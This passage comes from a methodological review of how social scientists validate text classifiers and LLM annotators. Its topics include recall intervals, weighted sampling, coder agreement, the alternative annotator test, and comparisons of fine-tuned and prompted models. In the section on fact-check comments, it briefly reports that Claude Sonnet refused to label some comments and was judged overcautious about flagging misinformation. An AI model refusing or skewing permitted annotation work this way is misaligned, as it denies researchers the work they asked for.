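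A recall of 0.75 measured on 8 cases has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.93. Even if the classifier had found all eight, the interval would extend down to 0.68. Personal behaviour was about ten times as common, and with around 81 cases the same recall would have an interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.83.

Small classes also affect comparisons between models. Oh and colleagues' fine-tuned model came first on every measure except recall on intent, where GPT-4o was slightly ahead. There were only eight negative-intent tweets, and classifying one of them differently changes the macro-averaged recall by about four points, so a single tweet could have decided the comparison.

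Estimating a recall of 0.75 to within ten percentage points takes about 72 true cases. Only about 1% of these tweets are true cases, so coders would have to read about 7,400 randomly chosen tweets to find that many. Most teams don't have the resources for this, so they enrich the sample with likely cases, as Stanley and colleagues did for vaccine regret.

Enrichment distorts precision, which depends on how common true cases are:

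precision = (recall × π) / [recall × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

Suppose a classifier finds 75 percent of true cases and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of all other posts. Its precision is 0.99 on a test set where half the posts are true cases, but 0.60 in a collection where only 1 percent are.

Researchers can correct for unequal sampling by weighting each post by one divided by its chance of selection. For example, Oh and colleagues' model flagged 3,715 of the 375,000 tweets as showing negative intent. If coders then read 300 of those and 700 of the rest, and found negative intent in 240 of the flagged tweets and 2 of the unflagged ones, the raw counts would give a recall of 240/242, or 0.99. But each flagged tweet in the sample would represent about 12 tweets, and each unflagged one about 530. With those weights, the model would have found about 2,970 cases and missed about 1,060, for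 a recall of 0.74.

The weighted recall estimate corrects for the enriched sampling but is imprecise. If the coders had found one missed case instead of two, recall would be 0.85, and with three it would be 0.65. Enrichment makes it possible to estimate precision with little coding, but the recall estimate depends on a few missed cases. Oversampling unflagged posts that the classifier was unsure about, or that contain relevant words, helps because misses are more likely among them. Every post still needs some chance of selection, since weights can't make up for posts that coders could never have seen.

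### Totals that match by accident

The coders' and the model's totals for personal vaccination behaviour were very close, at 10.1 and 9.84 percent, but misses and false alarms can cancel out. A simple identity shows when they do:

posts flagged / true cases = recall / precision

A classifier flags as many posts as there are true cases whenever its recall and precision are equal, whether both are 0.95 or both are 0.50. If 800 tweets contained 81 true cases and a classifier flagged 79, all 79 could be correct, for an F1 of 0.99. It could also have found 40 true cases, missed 41 and raised 39 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.50.

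In the mistrust study, the model flagged 36 of the 200 posts and a majority of the coders flagged 33, but only 22 posts were flagged by both.

Fine-tuning pushes a model towards the label frequencies in its training posts, so a match between its totals and the coders' is partly a result of training. The totals would no longer match if the construct became more common. Suppose 10 percent of posts are true cases and precision and recall are both 0.50, so the classifier also flags 10 percent. If the true share doubled to 20 percent and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, the share it flagged would rise only to about 14 percent.

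### How much agreement is enough

Oh and colleagues called their alphas acceptable. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) gives the usual rule of thumb that an alpha of 0.667 is the minimum for drawing any conclusions and 0.80 is good evidence of reliability. The alphas for all three parts of the vaccine codebook fall between those two values. Many researchers instead use the scale Landis and Koch proposed for kappa in 1977, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". An alpha of 0.71 can therefore be read as substantial agreement on the Landis and Koch scale but as only tentative evidence under the rule of thumb for alpha.

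Neither scale comes from a calculation of how much error a study can tolerate. Landis and Koch called their divisions arbitrary. Krippendorff described 0.667 as the "lowest conceivable limit", according to *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022), which questions whether such limits apply to tasks like translation. The paper that introduced *krippendorffsalpha* (2021), a software package for calculating alpha, uses bands much like Landis and Koch's but suggests that the right threshold may depend on context.

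Using one cut-off for every construct is a problem when some constructs are rare. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean each coded the same texts from 14 published political-science studies. They agreed 90 percent of the time on whether texts mentioned commercial issues and 72 percent of the time on gun control, yet alpha was lower for commercial issues (0.37) than for gun control (0.41). With only 100 texts per study, and few positive cases in some studies, a few labels could have changed alpha substantially.

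A cut-off also does not distinguish random disagreement from consistent disagreement. Two coders of hostility might get an alpha of 0.70 because both slip now and then, or because one always counts mockery as hostile and the other never does. Random slips make the labels noisier. A consistent difference means the coders are measuring two constructs, and a classifier trained on their combined labels will learn a mixture. Comparing how often each coder uses each label is a quick way to detect a consistent difference.

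### Human disagreement as a limit

If people can't agree on which posts express mistrust, no classifier can match all of them. The three raters in the mistrust study had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46. Fleiss' kappa measures chance-corrected agreement among three or more coders, and it almost equals Krippendorff's alpha when all of them label every post in a reasonably large sample. Von Bubnoff and colleagues say the value is moderate because inferring mistrust from short texts is subjective.

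This makes the model's F1 of 0.64 hard to interpret. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, point out that individual people also disagree with a majority vote, so even a human coder wouldn't get a perfect F1 against it, and the highest realistic score differs between tasks. We can estimate it for the mistrust study. If two coders use a label equally often, for a share π of posts, and we score one against the other, then:

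F1 = kappa + π × (1 − kappa)

The raters' kappa was 0.46 and the majority labelled 16.5% of posts as mistrustful, so one rater scored against another would have an F1 of about 0.55. A fourth rater of the same quality would do a little better against the majority, because a majority vote cancels some individual errors. The model's F1 of 0.64 is therefore about what we might expect from another person. By the majority's standard, it was still wrong about more than a third of the posts it flagged, and it labelled 19,159 posts as mistrustful.

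The formula also shows why researchers shouldn't compare a model's F1 directly with the coders' kappa. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) describes human agreement as an approximate ceiling on model performance and reports that the best model matched human reliability on synchronous dancing, where its F1 and the coders' kappa were both 0.79. But two coders with a kappa of 0.79 would have a higher F1 against each other, about 0.90 if half the texts described such dancing, so the model probably fell somewhat short of the human coders.

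Nakamura and colleagues compared their own labels with those of 13 models released between May 2024 and April 2026, all working from the same codebooks. In the seven studies where people agreed most, the average alpha between people was 0.61, and the average alpha between people and each model was between 0.47 and 0.64 for every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B. In the other seven studies, the average between people was 0.28, and the same models averaged between 0.29 and 0.44 with people.

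People and models also struggled with the same texts. In the more reliable studies, the models matched one of the three people 89 percent of the time when the other two agreed on a text, and 66 percent of the time when they disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues take this as evidence that the disputed texts are ambiguous, so they don't automatically count a mismatch with a human label as a model's error.

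This explanation seems right for vague codebooks, but the same pattern would appear if some texts were difficult. For example, a sarcastic post that requires knowledge of a local scandal may have one correct reading that some people and most models miss.

The limit that human disagreement sets on model agreement can also be raised. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for one task, on references to an adversary's domestic politics, with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Alpha between human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64 with the coders. Two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions. The coders had done no training or practice rounds and hadn't discussed difficult cases, so a trained team would probably have agreed more from the start.

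There is less evidence of this kind for fine-tuned classifiers. Nucita, Penna and colleagues (2026), in *AI and social science*, had three communication researchers sort about 2,490 Facebook posts from two Italian universities into eight categories, some of which overlap. They report that automated models, including a fine-tuned BERT, agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with one another, and recommend using such a model as an additional coder.

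### Majority votes or separate labels

A majority vote among three coders hides how close the vote was and counts the outvoted coder as mistaken. For a construct such as offensiveness, that coder may belong to the group the post targets and may have noticed something the other two missed.

Teams that keep the individual labels can score a classifier against each coder separately and average the results. They can also train on vote shares, so that a post that two of three coders called hostile has a target probability of 0.67 instead of 1. A classifier that learns these targets well gives intermediate probabilities to posts that people label differently.

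The final estimate can also reflect disagreement among coders. Nakamura and colleagues suggest identifying the posts with more than one defensible label, then counting all of them as "no" for a lower bound and as "yes" for an upper bound. If 8 percent of posts were clearly hostile and another 5 percent were arguably hostile, the study would report a range of 8 to 13 percent.

A majority vote makes sense when the codebook determines one right answer and coders disagree through carelessness. If they disagree because people read the post differently, a single label leaves out part of what the study is meant to measure.

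### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, replace the question of whether an F1 is high enough with a more practical one. Would a model represent the group of coders as well as one of its own members does? They recommend at least three people, who all label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items. The test then proceeds as follows:

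1. Leave out one person, say Ana, and compare her label for each post with the labels of the others. Do the same for the model. The score for each is the share of the remaining people who chose the same label.
2. Calculate the share of posts on which the model scored at least as well as Ana, and the share on which Ana scored at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Use a t-test to check whether the model's share is greater than Ana's share minus an allowance, ε.
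4. Repeat this for every person, adjusting for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose that, out of 100 posts, the model is closer than Ana to the other coders on 10, further away on 12 and level with her on 78. The share of posts on which each is at least as close as the other is 0.88 for the model and 0.90 for Ana. With ε at 0.15, the model wins this comparison, with a p-value of about 0.003, but with ε at zero it doesn't. Passing therefore means that the model is not much worse than a person, where ε sets how much worse it can be.

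Calderon and colleagues justify the allowance, ε, by the cost of human labels, and suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers such as students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. When they varied ε, almost every model passed on almost every dataset above 0.3, and almost none passed below 0.05. A researcher who picks ε after seeing the results can therefore get nearly any verdict.

The test covered ten datasets and six models of the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. At least one model passed on nine of the datasets with some form of prompting, but results varied even between questions about the same texts.

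Rare labels cause the same problem in this test as with raw agreement. Expert raters gave 89 percent of the summaries in one dataset the top score for consistency, so a model that always gave the top score would tie with nearly every rater and pass. A model that never found vaccination intent would also pass on Oh and colleagues' dataset of tweets, if enough coders had labelled them. Only about 3 percent of the tweets expressed any intent, so a coder could do better than the model on only a few percent, which is well within the allowance. Calderon and colleagues suggest weighting each item by the inverse frequency of its majority label, so that errors on rare labels count for more.

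Their recommended setup doesn't fit many social-media studies, in which two coders overlap on a few hundred posts and then divide up the rest. For a study with one trusted expert, they suggest checking whether the model or a newly recruited non-expert comes closer to the expert's labels. A model can look good in this comparison if the recruits label poorly, so they ask researchers to describe the recruits and publish their labels.

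Omar and colleagues, who include all three creators of the original test, removed the requirement that the same people label every post. Their version repeatedly resamples the posts and draws three human labels for each. It then replaces one of the three with the model's label and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha falls. By default, the model may increase disagreement by a tenth. If alpha between people is 0.71, their disagreement is 0.29, so alpha with the model included should stay above about 0.68. The model passes only if this holds in at least 95 percent of the resamples.

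The test was run on 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, and 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of the 201 combinations tested, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. The result depended mostly on the task. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a loneliness dataset where alpha between human coders was 0.90. For models that passed, about 100 items were often enough to show it.

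One dataset had an independent answer key, which allowed a check on the test itself. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

The test is uninformative when people hardly agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once alpha between people fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. A model can also pass while disagreeing with a minority of annotators. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when compared with all the annotators together. Omar and colleagues also ran the test within each of 13 demographic groups. Only one model passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators.

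Both studies tested prompted models, but a team can use the same procedure to test a fine-tuned classifier. The choice of coders then needs more care, because the classifier may pass easily when compared with the people who labelled its training posts but fail when compared with new coders who follow the same codebook.

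## Comparisons of fine-tuned and prompted models

To find out whether fine-tuning is worth the extra labelling, researchers have several models label the same human-coded posts and score each against the coders' labels, as Oh and colleagues did with their vaccine tweets. A model also scores higher for matching any unwritten habits of the coders, which a fine-tuned model can learn from its training posts.

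### What the prompt leaves out

In *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied how Reddit users respond to three claims that the fact-checker PolitiFact had rated false or mostly false. The claims were that one couple owns almost all of California's water, that Donald Trump told Americans to drink or inject bleach to cure COVID-19, and that tattoos on Kilmar García's knuckles prove he belongs to the MS-13 gang. Two annotators labelled 900 comments as belief (supporting the claim), fact-check (correcting it) or other, with a kappa of 0.75. The final set had 100 comments per label for each claim.

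Lee and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and compared them with seven models that were not trained on the comments. These included Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash Lite 2.5, all queried in April 2026. The study used five-fold cross-validation, splitting the comments into five equal parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating this until each part had served as the test set. The spread of the five scores gives a rough idea of how much a result depends on which comments were used for training.

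RoBERTa had a macro F1 of 0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.07 across the five rounds, and DistilBERT had 0.59. The best untrained model, Haiku, had 0.50. Both fine-tuned models beat all seven others on every claim. The gain was largest for belief, where RoBERTa had an F1 of 0.52 and Haiku 0.34, although RoBERTa's belief score had a standard deviation of 0.12.

The untrained models got these scores by choosing between generic labels such as "spreads misinformation" and "corrects misinformation". Their prompt didn't include the codebook, which counted ridicule and political humour about bleach as belief. A joke about drinking bleach doesn't obviously spread misinformation, so a model that chose another label may have been following its instructions correctly. When Lee and colleagues replaced the generic labels with more specific ones, such as "outrage" and "insistence", the belief scores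 rose sharply:

| | Macro F1, generic labels | Macro F1, specific labels | Belief F1, generic labels | Belief F1, specific labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Gemini Flash Lite 2.5 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The figures for specific labels are unweighted averages of the published scores for the three claims. On belief, all three models slightly exceeded RoBERTa's 0.52. Lee and colleagues attribute Sonnet's score of 0.17 to safety training that made it less likely to label a comment as spreading misinformation. Sonnet refused to label five of the 900 comments, but vague wording seems at least as good an explanation for the rest.

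RoBERTa still had a higher macro F1 than Sonnet on every claim, by 0.04, 0.10 and 0.02, but only the gap on the bleach claim was as large as the standard deviation of RoBERTa's own scores. Most of the remaining lead came from the "other" label, on which RoBERTa had an F1 of 0.64 and Sonnet averaged about 0.51. About 78 percent of the annotators' disagreements also involved that label. RoBERTa was trained on hundreds of examples of how these two annotators applied it, which Sonnet did not have.

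The specific labels also had flaws. Lee and colleagues wrote them after reading the annotated comments, which may have helped the prompted models. On the other hand, they describe counting the answer "photoshop" as "other" for the tattoo claim, although their codebook lists pointing out digital manipulation as fact-checking.

Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, found a similar problem on a larger scale. They replaced the classifiers in 24 computational linguistics conference papers with a single untrained model, keeping each paper's test texts, label definitions and metric. The model, TypeSafe's Jev, takes a text and a question with fixed answers and returns a probability for each answer. The texts ranged from tweets to legal judgments.

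Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets, counting a shortfall of up to half a point out of 100 as a match. Those 12 included all eight test sets where the published method hadn't been trained on the paper's own labels, but only four of the 38 where it had. Šuppa and Kopčan found Jev significantly better on eight test sets, significantly worse on 30, and unclear on the other eight. They had picked 15 of the 24 papers because they expected them to be hard, so Jev might match a larger share of papers in general.

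On 18 of the 34 test sets where Jev scored lower, Šuppa and Kopčan attributed the shortfall mainly to a convention that the label's name didn't convey. In one set of 900 hateful posts, annotators had used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. They gave the label to 150 posts, and Jev gave it to 85. A language model drafted these explanations and one of the two researchers checked them, so they are informed guesses. When the researchers added sentences stating the conventions to the prompts, scores rose by 2.5 points on average. Fully optimised prompts raised them by 14.4 points, so the conventions they wrote down explain only part of the gap.

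The incitement example also shows that a classifier can score higher and still be a worse measure. In a study that counts calls for violence, Jev's literal reading may be closer to the construct than the annotators' labels are. If so, a fine-tuned classifier that found all 150 posts would score higher against those labels but overcount calls for violence.

### When metrics pick different winners

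In *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026) collected 1,633 pairs, each consisting of a social-media post and a person or group it mentions, such as Hillary Clinton or religious people. Between four and seven people rated how much trust, sociability and competence each post attributed to its target, from −3 to +3, and the researchers averaged the ratings. They fine-tuned BERTweet, an encoder pre-trained on tweets, on 60 percent of the pairs and prompted six other models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, with and without examples. The test set had about 327 pairs.

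When they reduced the ratings to low, neutral and high, the results were:

| | BERTweet accuracy | Best prompted accuracy | BERTweet F1 | Best prompted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.79 | 0.86 (GPT-4o) | 0.59 | 0.78 (GPT-4o) |
| Sociability | 0.81 | 0.83 (GPT-5.2) | 0.54 | 0.74 (GPT-5.2) |
| Competence | 0.74 | 0.67 (Qwen3) | 0.50 | 0.59 (GPT-4o) |

On the full seven-point scale, BERTweet had the best accuracy for sociability and competence, and GPT-4o had the best accuracy for trust and the best F1 for all three. In total, BERTweet did best in three of the twelve comparisons, all on accuracy.

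The gap between BERTweet's accuracy and its F1 suggests that it rarely or never identified neutral posts correctly. Ayesh and colleagues describe their F1 as weighted by label frequency, but the three-label scores are too far below the accuracies for that, so they are probably plain averages over the labels. A model with an F1 of 0.81 on both low and high sociability that never correctly identified a neutral post would average (0.81 + 0.81 + 0) / 3 = 0.54, which is BERTweet's score. Only about 5 percent of the pairs were neutral on sociability, or about 17 in the test set. GPT-5.2's large lead in F1 could therefore depend mostly on those few posts. Its lead in accuracy amounts to about seven posts.

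Ayesh and colleagues used a single split of the data and reported no measure of spread. The 95 percent interval for an accuracy of 0.81 on 327 posts is about four points either way, and the difference on sociability falls within it. The top score among the dozen prompted set-ups is also partly due to luck, because the best set-up was chosen using the test scores.

BERTweet did best relative to the prompted models on competence, which the human raters agreed on least (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.30, compared with 0.60 for trust). This may be because BERTweet learned how these raters used the scale, including their tendency to avoid extreme scores for competence.

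Prompting outperformed fine-tuning more clearly in an older comparison. In *Optimizing Social Media Annotation of HPV Vaccine Skepticism and Misinformation* (Sun, Pendyala and colleagues, 2024), three research assistants labelled 1,050 tweets about the human papillomavirus vaccine as in favour, against, or neutral or unclear. GPT-4 Turbo had a macro F1 of 0.90 with a detailed prompt and six labelled examples, while three open models fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation scored between 0.77 and 0.81.

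GPT-4 Turbo's 0.90 was the best of 42 combinations of prompt and examples, all scored on the same 378 tweets. Selection can't explain the whole gap, though, since GPT-4o-mini scored about 0.85 with no examples. A bigger problem is that the fine-tuned models may have been scored on a different test set. Their published accuracies of 0.8919, 0.8829 and 0.8649 correspond to 99, 98 and 96 correct out of 111, and none matches a whole number of tweets out of 378. A random 111 of these tweets would include about nine neutral ones, so the macro F1 would be very unstable.

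Sun and colleagues also kept only the 756 tweets on which all three assistants agreed. They dropped the other 28 percent of a random sample, probably the hardest tweets, so the scores don't measure how well either kind of model would classify such tweets in the full collection.

### How many labelled posts fine-tuning needs

In *Stay Tuned*, Griswold, Robbins and Pollard (2025) measured stance towards Joe Biden and Donald Trump in tweets from around the 2020 election. Two coders scored each tweet from −1 to 1. For each candidate, they trained models on 200 tweets and used another 50 to check the training. They then tested the models on 626 others, including 126 that mentioned both men.

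With so few training tweets, fine-tuning didn't significantly improve the two encoders. It did improve GPT-4o, whose scores already had a correlation of 0.78 with the coders' before tuning. The fine-tuned GPT-4o consistently did best, but its lead over prompting with four examples or step-by-step reasoning was often not statistically significant. Griswold and colleagues used a single split of the data because tuning the GPT models was expensive.

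Šuppa and Kopčan tested more directly what labels add. They gave several methods the same 500 training labels, plus a validation set, and measured how much of the gap between untrained Jev and the published method each one closed. Across 13 tasks, a fine-tuned encoder closed a median of 59 percent of the gap, while low-rank adaptation of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, closed 97 percent.

The labels also helped improve Jev's questions without changing its weights. A search program tried many rewordings, and a small statistical model combined the answers. This closed 72 percent of the gap. On EZ-STANCE, a collection of social-media posts labelled for stance, Jev's macro F1 rose from 60.7 to 77.0, compared with 69.8 for the encoder and 81.2 for the published method. Much of the benefit of fine-tuning therefore seems to come from the information in the labels, which a prompted model can also use.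 The fine-tuned Qwen model was still significantly better than Jev with the improved questions on six of the 13 tasks and worse on none.

The wins in these studies add up as follows:

| | What is counted | Fine-tuned ahead | Prompted level or ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 3 claims, RoBERTa against the best prompted model, either set of labels | 3 | 0 |
| Ayesh and colleagues | 12 scores, BERTweet against the best prompted model | 3 | 9 |
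| Šuppa and Kopčan | 38 test sets whose published method learned from the paper's labels | 34 | 4 |
| Griswold and colleagues | 4 groups of users' tweets, GPT-4o with and without tuning | 4 | 0 |
| Sun and colleagues | 3 tuned open models against GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 3 |

These counts weight narrow and wide wins equally, and several of the tuned GPT-4o's wins are within the margin of error. The fine-tuned models in the second and last rows were also much weaker before tuning than the prompted models they were compared with. Griswold and colleagues made the fairest comparison in this respect, because they tested the same model before and after tuning.

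Earlier comparisons tested models that researchers no longer use. Ziems, Held and colleagues prompted 13 models on 25 benchmarks and found that they didn't beat the best fine-tuned classifiers at labelling (*Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?*, 2023). In the same year, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli reported that ChatGPT outperformed crowd workers. That finding helped make prompting popular, but crowd workers are easier to outperform than a classifier trained on careful labels.

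### Training on another model's labels

Large models are much slower than fine-tuned encoders. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025), a fine-tuned encoder took 0.02 seconds per text and GPT-5 took 5.5 seconds. At those speeds, labelling 400,000 posts one at a time would take about two hours with the encoder and 25 days with GPT-5. One solution is to have a large model label a training set and then fine-tune an encoder on those labels.

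*Supervised Text Classification with LLM-Generated Training Labels* tested this on 14 tasks from published social science, using GPT-4. For each task, the researchers revised their prompt on 250 human-labelled texts and had GPT-4 label another 1,250 texts five times each. They kept the roughly 85 percent on which all five answers agreed, trained encoders on them, and tested the encoders on 1,000 human-labelled texts. The median F1 scores were:

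| Training labels | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 human | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 human | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| About 1,000 from GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

GPT-4 had a median F1 of 0.59 when given a few examples. The researchers describe the encoders trained on GPT-4's labels as comparable to those trained on human labels, with a median gap of 0.039. This matches the result for BERT, but the gaps for DistilBERT and RoBERTa were 0.10 and 0.13.

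The source of the training labels also changed the direction of BERT's errors. BERT trained on human labels had a median precision of 0.71 and recall of 0.54, while BERT trained on GPT-4's labels had 0.50 and 0.74. With human labels, BERT therefore flagged about 0.8 texts per true case, and with GPT-4's labels, about 1.5. These ratios are rough because they use medians over 14 tasks, but they suggest that of two studies with nearly the same F1, one could report a construct to be twice as common as the other does.

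An encoder trained on GPT-4's labels also learns GPT-4's mistakes. If researchers also tested it on GPT-4's labels, they would count each inherited mistake as correct. Keeping only the texts that GPT-4 labelled the same way all five times doesn't remove the mistakes it makes every time, so the test needs human labels. In this design, people still had to label the 1,000 test texts and the 250 texts used to revise the prompt, so GPT-4 reduced the human labelling from about 2,000 texts per task to 1,250.

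### Test posts in the training data

Test-data contamination occurs when a model's pre-training data include the test posts, perhaps with their labels. The model can then score higher on those posts than it would on new ones, partly because it has memorized them. Researchers can rarely check for this because most developers don't publish their training data.

Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues reduced the risk of contamination by not publishing most of their test sets. They compared nine prompted models with fine-tuned encoders on 14 sets of parliamentary speeches, news articles and web pages. GPT-5 and GPT-4o ranked highest on average, and the encoders came third. Most prompted models matched or beat the encoder at classifying sentiment, but the encoders beat most of them at classifying topic and genre. The researchers suggest that sentiment is a broad idea that models already understand, while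 topic and genre follow specific guidelines. This is plausible, but the sentiment sets were also the only public ones, so contamination could produce the same pattern.

The 14 social-science tasks came from password-protected archives for the same reason. However, Griswold and colleagues warn that a later version of a hosted model can learn from earlier users' queries, which could include the test posts.

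New labels on old posts only partly protect against contamination. About nine in ten of the posts in the warmth and competence study came from a public dataset released in 2016 with stance labels. Those labels correlate at 0.61 to 0.71 with the new ratings, so a model that had memorized them would have an advantage. Šuppa and Kopčan didn't test for contamination either. Contamination would have raised Jev's scores, so it can't explain Jev's many losses, but it makes the 12 matches less certain.

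### Learning the labels without the construct

Griswold and colleagues also trained models on labels inferred from politicians' party membership instead of human annotation. They collected 20,442 tweets about Biden or Trump by members of Congress, and labelled each one positive if its author belonged to the candidate's party and negative otherwise. On 200 tweets that the researchers scored by hand, the party labels correlated with their scores at 0.87.

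Training on these labels made the models much better at predicting the party labels of other politicians' tweets. But a Republican's criticism of Trump is labelled positive, and a model can match that label by recognising that a Republican wrote the tweet. A high score on these tweets therefore doesn't show whether a model is detecting stance or party.

The tweets by ordinary users provided a better test because people had labeled them by judging stance directly. One of the encoders, DeBERTa, improved significantly on these tweets after training on the party labels, although training on the 200 hand-coded tweets hadn't helped it. It had therefore learned something about stance from the party labels, but it had also learned to give nearly every tweet an extreme score, so it no longer distinguished mild from strong support.

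Researchers can check whether a fine-tuned classifier picked up habits from its human coders by comparing it with a prompted model. They collect the posts on which the two models disagree and have new coders label them from the written codebook, without seeing either model's answer. If the new labels match the prompted model's, the fine-tuned model has probably learned something that isn't in the codebook.

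## Sarcasm, idiom and other systematic errors

Two classifiers can have the same F1 score even if one makes scattered mistakes and the other misclassifies most sarcastic posts. Researchers can distinguish these cases through error analysis, which means reading the misclassified posts and looking for what they have in common. They sample the false positives and false negatives separately, sort each sample by the language feature that seems to have caused the mistake, and count the posts under each cause. They then score the classifier separately on posts with and without the suspected feature.

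### Reading the misclassified posts

Green, Shea and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Human and ChatGPT Classification Performance*, studied comments in which people object to something another user wrote. Crowdworkers had labelled 560 comments, collected from YouTube and Twitter in 2021, for seven tactics: physical threat, moral corruption, logical disqualification, self-control, space control (telling someone to leave or be quiet), ad hominem (insulting the person) and "content threat" (attacking what the person said). Some comments had more than one label (647 labels in total). Green and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken, with four prompts. They then closely examined the mistakes of GPT-4, which they judged the best of the three.

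Researchers should sample missed cases and false positives separately, because one kind of mistake can far outnumber the other. When a prompt required GPT-4 to answer yes or no for each tactic, its recall for content threat was 0.74 and its precision was 0.17. The reference labels included 87 content threats, so GPT-4 found 64, missed 23 and wrongly flagged about 308 other comments. A random sample of 50 of these mistakes would include only three or four misses, too few to learn much about them.

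Green and colleagues attribute the false alarms to confusion between insults aimed at a person and insults aimed at what the person said. For example, GPT-4 labelled "You're a Trump supporter. How much more dimwitted can you get?" as an attack on content. But only 270 comments had the ad hominem label, so at least about 38 of the false alarms must have another explanation.

Other mistakes involved language that depends on cultural knowledge. Human annotators labelled "LET'S GO BRANDON!!" as an insult because the phrase stands in for an obscene one about Joe Biden, but GPT-4's explanation described the writer as apparently cheering for someone called Brandon. GPT-4 also labelled a comment beginning "Oh stfu and go away" as a content threat instead of space control. Green and colleagues suspect that it reacted to the words "murder", "crime" and "racist" later in the comment.

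They don't report how many mistakes each pattern accounts for. They also relied partly on GPT-4's explanations to identify causes. The prompt required the yes or no before the reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't have affected the answer and may not show what did. A better test is to change one feature of the comment and classify it again. If GPT-4 gives the right label once "stfu" becomes "shut up", the acronym probably caused the mistake.

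A few apparent mistakes may come from the definition. One writer said that Thomas Jefferson had predicted a need for regular revolution, and added "I'm ready." The reference label was physical threat, but GPT-4's output described the comment as implying drastic action, not violence towards a specific person or their group. Green and colleagues call this a contradiction, but the output makes sense if a threat needs a specific target. Tai and Li's procedure, which starts by checking what the written rule supports, would catch such cases before anyone counted them as model errors.

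Researchers also need to count how often a feature appears in posts that the classifier got right. If 30 of 100 misclassified posts contain an acronym, but so do 30 percent of the correctly classified ones, acronyms probably aren't causing the mistakes. Researchers need to mark the feature in a sample of all posts and compare precision and recall between posts with and without it. If the feature is rare, they have to collect extra posts that contain it.

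### Slang, idiom and emoji

Slang often gives a familiar word a new meaning within a group, and an idiom's meaning doesn't follow from its individual words. In tweets about cannabis, for example, "wasted" and "faded" often describe a pleasant high. Daniulaityte, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *When 'Bad' is 'Good'*, tested how such language affects sentiment classification on 3,000 drug-related tweets that they had labelled as positive, negative or neutral. VADER, a published list of words with sentiment scores and some rules for combining them, had an F1 of 0.51, although earlier research had reported 0.96 on general tweets. A classifier trained on the labelled drug tweets had an F1 of 0.67.

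That classifier was a support vector machine, an older method, and used only weighted counts of single words and word pairs. It therefore couldn't have used the whole sentence to interpret "faded". Its advantage probably came from labels that reflected how people use such words when talking about drugs, and it might do badly on a wider collection of posts in which "faded" usually describes jeans.

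Slang also affects which posts researchers collect. Daniulaityte and colleagues searched for "blunt" and "spice" only alongside words such as "smoke", and they excluded phrases such as "Emily Blunt" and "pumpkin spice latte". These rules kept out irrelevant tweets, but a tweet that used only slang the researchers didn't know wouldn't have reached the coders, so it couldn't have been counted as a classifier error.

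Newer models take the surrounding words into account, but they can still misread a phrase whose meaning has recently changed. "Let's go Brandon" became an insult in late 2021, and the first version of GPT-4 had little training data from after September of that year. If Green and colleagues used that version, its training data may contain few examples of the phrase as an insult. A model trained later would probably recognise the insult but could make the same mistake with a phrase whose meaning changed last month.

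Researchers can test whether a classifier handles an idiom by scoring it separately on posts that use the phrase literally and posts that use it figuratively. A classifier that ignores context would tend to give both groups the same label, so it would score much lower on one of them. Its overall score could still be high if one use were much more common than the other.

Emojis need a similar test. One comment that GPT-4 misclassified told someone to "stop drinking so much koolaid", an idiom for believing something uncritically, and included several clown and sheep emojis. Human annotators read the emojis as if the writer had typed the insults "clown" and "sheep", while GPT-4 labelled the comment a content threat. The idiom and the emojis both express contempt, so it is unclear from this example alone which of them GPT-4 missed. Running the comment once without the emojis and once with the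 idiom in plain words would help to separate their effects.

Researchers sometimes remove evidence of sarcasm when they clean their data. Zhang, Faseeh and colleagues (2025) deleted special characters from Reddit comments before training the classifier in *Enhancing sarcasm detection on social media*. If cleaning also deletes emojis, a classifier can't learn what they mean, however many labelled posts it is trained on.

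### One post, two vaccines

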